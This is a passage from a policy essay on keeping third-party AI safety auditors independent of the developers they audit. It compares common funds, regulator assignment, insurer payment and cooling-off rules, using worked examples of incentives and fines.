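Suppose six developers each need a $4 million audit every year and pay for it through a shared fund, which collects $24 million. One of them gets a harsh report and wants to punish the auditor. If it had hired the auditor itself, it could deny the auditor $4 million in fees. With the fund, the most it could do is withhold its own contribution, a sixth of the fund's income, and that might not reduce the auditor's pay at all. If contributions are compulsory, it can't withhold them.

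The Illinois act already makes each large developer pay a share of what it costs the state to administer the law. The legislature could extend this charge, which now covers officials' work, to cover the audits too. Developers would pay about the same as under a system of private fees, but they would no longer choose their auditors.

A fund's independence depends on who runs it. If the six developers controlled its board, an auditor would have to please six companies instead of one, and all six might prefer auditors who don't ask for much. A voluntary fund has the same weakness, because its members could agree to shrink it. The formula for contributions also matters more if payment is voluntary. If contributions were proportional to revenue, a company with half the industry's revenue would supply half the fund, so its threat to leave would be serious.

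The fund also has to choose the auditors itself, since lenient firms would still win more work if developers kept the choice.

### Auditors assigned by a regulator

A regulator could both assign the auditor and pay it from taxes or a levy on developers. This proposal is the closest of all to the Gujarat trial. An auditor could be strict without risking its next assignment, as long as the regulator didn't object to strict reports.

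That last condition could fail. A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals may not welcome bad news about them, and an agency that picks auditors by hand can stop picking those who report it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. Random assignment would help limit both kinds of influence, but it needs a list of firms that can all do the work. Gujarat had many certified auditors, who mostly took standard measurements. AI audits need different kinds of specialists, and an expert in biological weapons can't replace an expert in computer security.

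Budgets could also be a problem, since Connecticut's department has to run its pilot "within available appropriations", which might be small in a bad year. A levy is therefore safer than general taxes.

Developers could fairly object that a randomly chosen firm might also consult for a competitor and expose their secrets. A rule could let the developer strike one firm from the list before the draw. If five firms qualified, each of the remaining four would have a 25% chance of getting the job. The developer might strike the strictest firm instead of the one it trusted least with its secrets, so the list would need to be long enough that removing one firm would make little difference.

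### Payment by insurers

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI, opposes all IVO laws because developers would usually choose and pay the verifiers. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. Supporters of these laws, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy writer Dean Ball, argue that private verifiers know the technology better than agencies do and that competition will keep their standards high.

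An insurer that misjudges a developer's safety loses its own money when something goes wrong, so it wants accurate testing before it sets a price. It would pay for that testing out of the premium. Unlike an auditor on a fixed fee, it has a direct reason to fire an assessor who is too lenient with the developer. Regulators would not have to decide which test is best. Brundage and colleagues also see a role for insurers, and urge governments to decide quickly which AI risks ordinary policies may exclude.

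The argument works best for losses that an insurer could actually pay. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, and the worst AI accidents could go far beyond that. Suppose a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the possible damage is $100 billion, and a stricter assessment would cut the yearly chance of disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. The public's expected loss falls by

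0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million,

but the insurer's falls by only

0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million.

The insurer would therefore refuse to spend more than $1 million on an assessment that was worth $100 million to everyone else. A higher policy limit would narrow the gap, if any insurer would sell one. No insurance contract could give the right incentive for disasters that nobody could pay for, such as one that killed millions of people.

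Insurers also compete for customers, so a developer can get quotes from several and choose the one with the least intrusive assessor. An insurer that undercharged would eventually lose money, but because these disasters are so rare, the loss might come after the manager who sold the policy had retired.

### Records, witnesses and penalties

A rule on payments can work only if somebody can find out about the payment, which was one weakness of the tipping laws.

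| Remedy | What record there is of an improper benefit | Who might report it | What the auditor could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift ban with a published fee | Good for money, poor for meals and favours | Colleagues and competing auditors | A fine or licence, if the law provides for either |
| Donations only | Bank records name the donor but not always the source of the donor's wealth | Journalists and other donors | Its reputation, and later donations |
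| Common fund | Any direct payment from a developer stands out | The fund's staff, and rival developers | Future work from the fund |
| Regulator | The same, and the state can inspect the accounts | Officials and auditors left off the list | Its place on the list, and possibly its liberty |
| Insurer | The same for payments, though developers and insurers have other dealings | The insurer, which is cheated if the assessor is lenient | Its contract, and perhaps damages |

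In the last three rows, the auditor has no ordinary reason to receive money from the developer. An inspector who found a $50,000 transfer between them would only need to ask what it was for. Where developers pay auditors every month, an auditor can bill the same $50,000 as extra testing. Publishing the contract helps, but someone still has to judge whether the testing took place.

Changing who hires the auditor also changes which criminal laws apply. If a fund or an insurer hires the laboratory, a secret payment from the developer could be commercial bribery, because the developer is no longer the laboratory's client. If a government agency hires the laboratory to do part of the agency's job, the laws on bribing officials may apply. A thank-you payment that wasn't made in exchange for anything would still be legal in many states unless the audit law banned it.

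For all of these remedies, it isn't obvious who would notice a violation. Rival developers are perhaps the most promising candidates, because a company that has had a harsh audit will want to know why its competitor had an easy one. But it can't see the competitor's evidence, and it may only be resentful about its own result. A duty on recipients to report improper gifts, as in South Korea, doesn't depend on anyone else noticing.

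### A job offer worth $3 million

A job offer is a harder test of these remedies than cash because it is worth more and is usually legal. The figures below are illustrative.

An auditor earns $250,000 a year at a laboratory. While writing a report on a developer's model, the auditor hears that the developer would like to offer them a job at $1 million a year. If they stay for four years, the gain is

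4 × ($1,000,000 − $250,000) = $3,000,000.

Nobody has mentioned the report. Under the deterrence condition used for the tipping laws, if the chance of being caught and punished is one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $30 million to make the auditor refuse on grounds of cost alone. No court would fine a salaried researcher that much, and the Illinois act wouldn't impose a fine on them at all. The threat of losing their licence to audit would be weak because they are leaving the profession.

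Suppose a mild report saves a developer $50 million in contracts with cautious customers. The highest fine in Illinois for a first violation is $1 million, or 2% of that gain, so it wouldn't deter the developer even if the state caught every violation. The federal bill's daily fines could reach $100 million after 100 days, which would be enough if the authorities caught at least half of violations. But those fines apply only if the developer's offer violates the bill, and a job offer with no stated link to the report probably doesn't count as a payment that depends on the results.

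The job offer might even cost the developer nothing on net, since it would get a good researcher's work in return for a salary at the going rate. A $3 million cash payment would leave the developer $3 million poorer, and it would need a false invoice to explain the money.

When a developer hires an evaluator, there will be good records of it, including an employment contract, a payroll entry and possibly an online announcement. But investigators lack proof of why the developer made the offer, and developers often hire safety researchers for legitimate reasons.

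A cooling-off period, like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley, avoids that question because it depends only on dates. Brundage and colleagues recommend one for moves in both directions between AI companies and auditors. Illinois already requires the audit report to name the people who worked on it, so with a one-year rule, an official could compare those names with the developer's payroll. Suppose this catches 90% of breaches. The penalty then has to exceed $50 million ÷ 0.9, or about $55.6 million. If the regulator could cancel the tainted report, and the developer lost its $50 million in contracts as a result, a further fine of $10 million would be enough:

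0.9 × ($50 million + $10 million) = $54 million.

The fine is much smaller than the developer's gain from the mild report, and it works only because the breach is easy to see and the developer can't keep that gain.

The auditor may still hope for the job after a year's wait. If they think there is an even chance the developer will want them then, the expected gain falls from $3 million to $1.5 million, or six years of their present salary. A two-year gap would reduce it further, but it would also deter honest specialists who don't want to give up two years of their careers for a job at a laboratory. The law could make developers contribute to a fund that pays people during the gap. At $250,000 a year, that would cost little compared with the contracts at stake.

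The law would better protect the current report if it also required an auditor who discusses a job with the developer to disclose the talks immediately and leave the audit. Otherwise, only the auditor, who wants the job, and the developer, which wants the report, would know about the offer.
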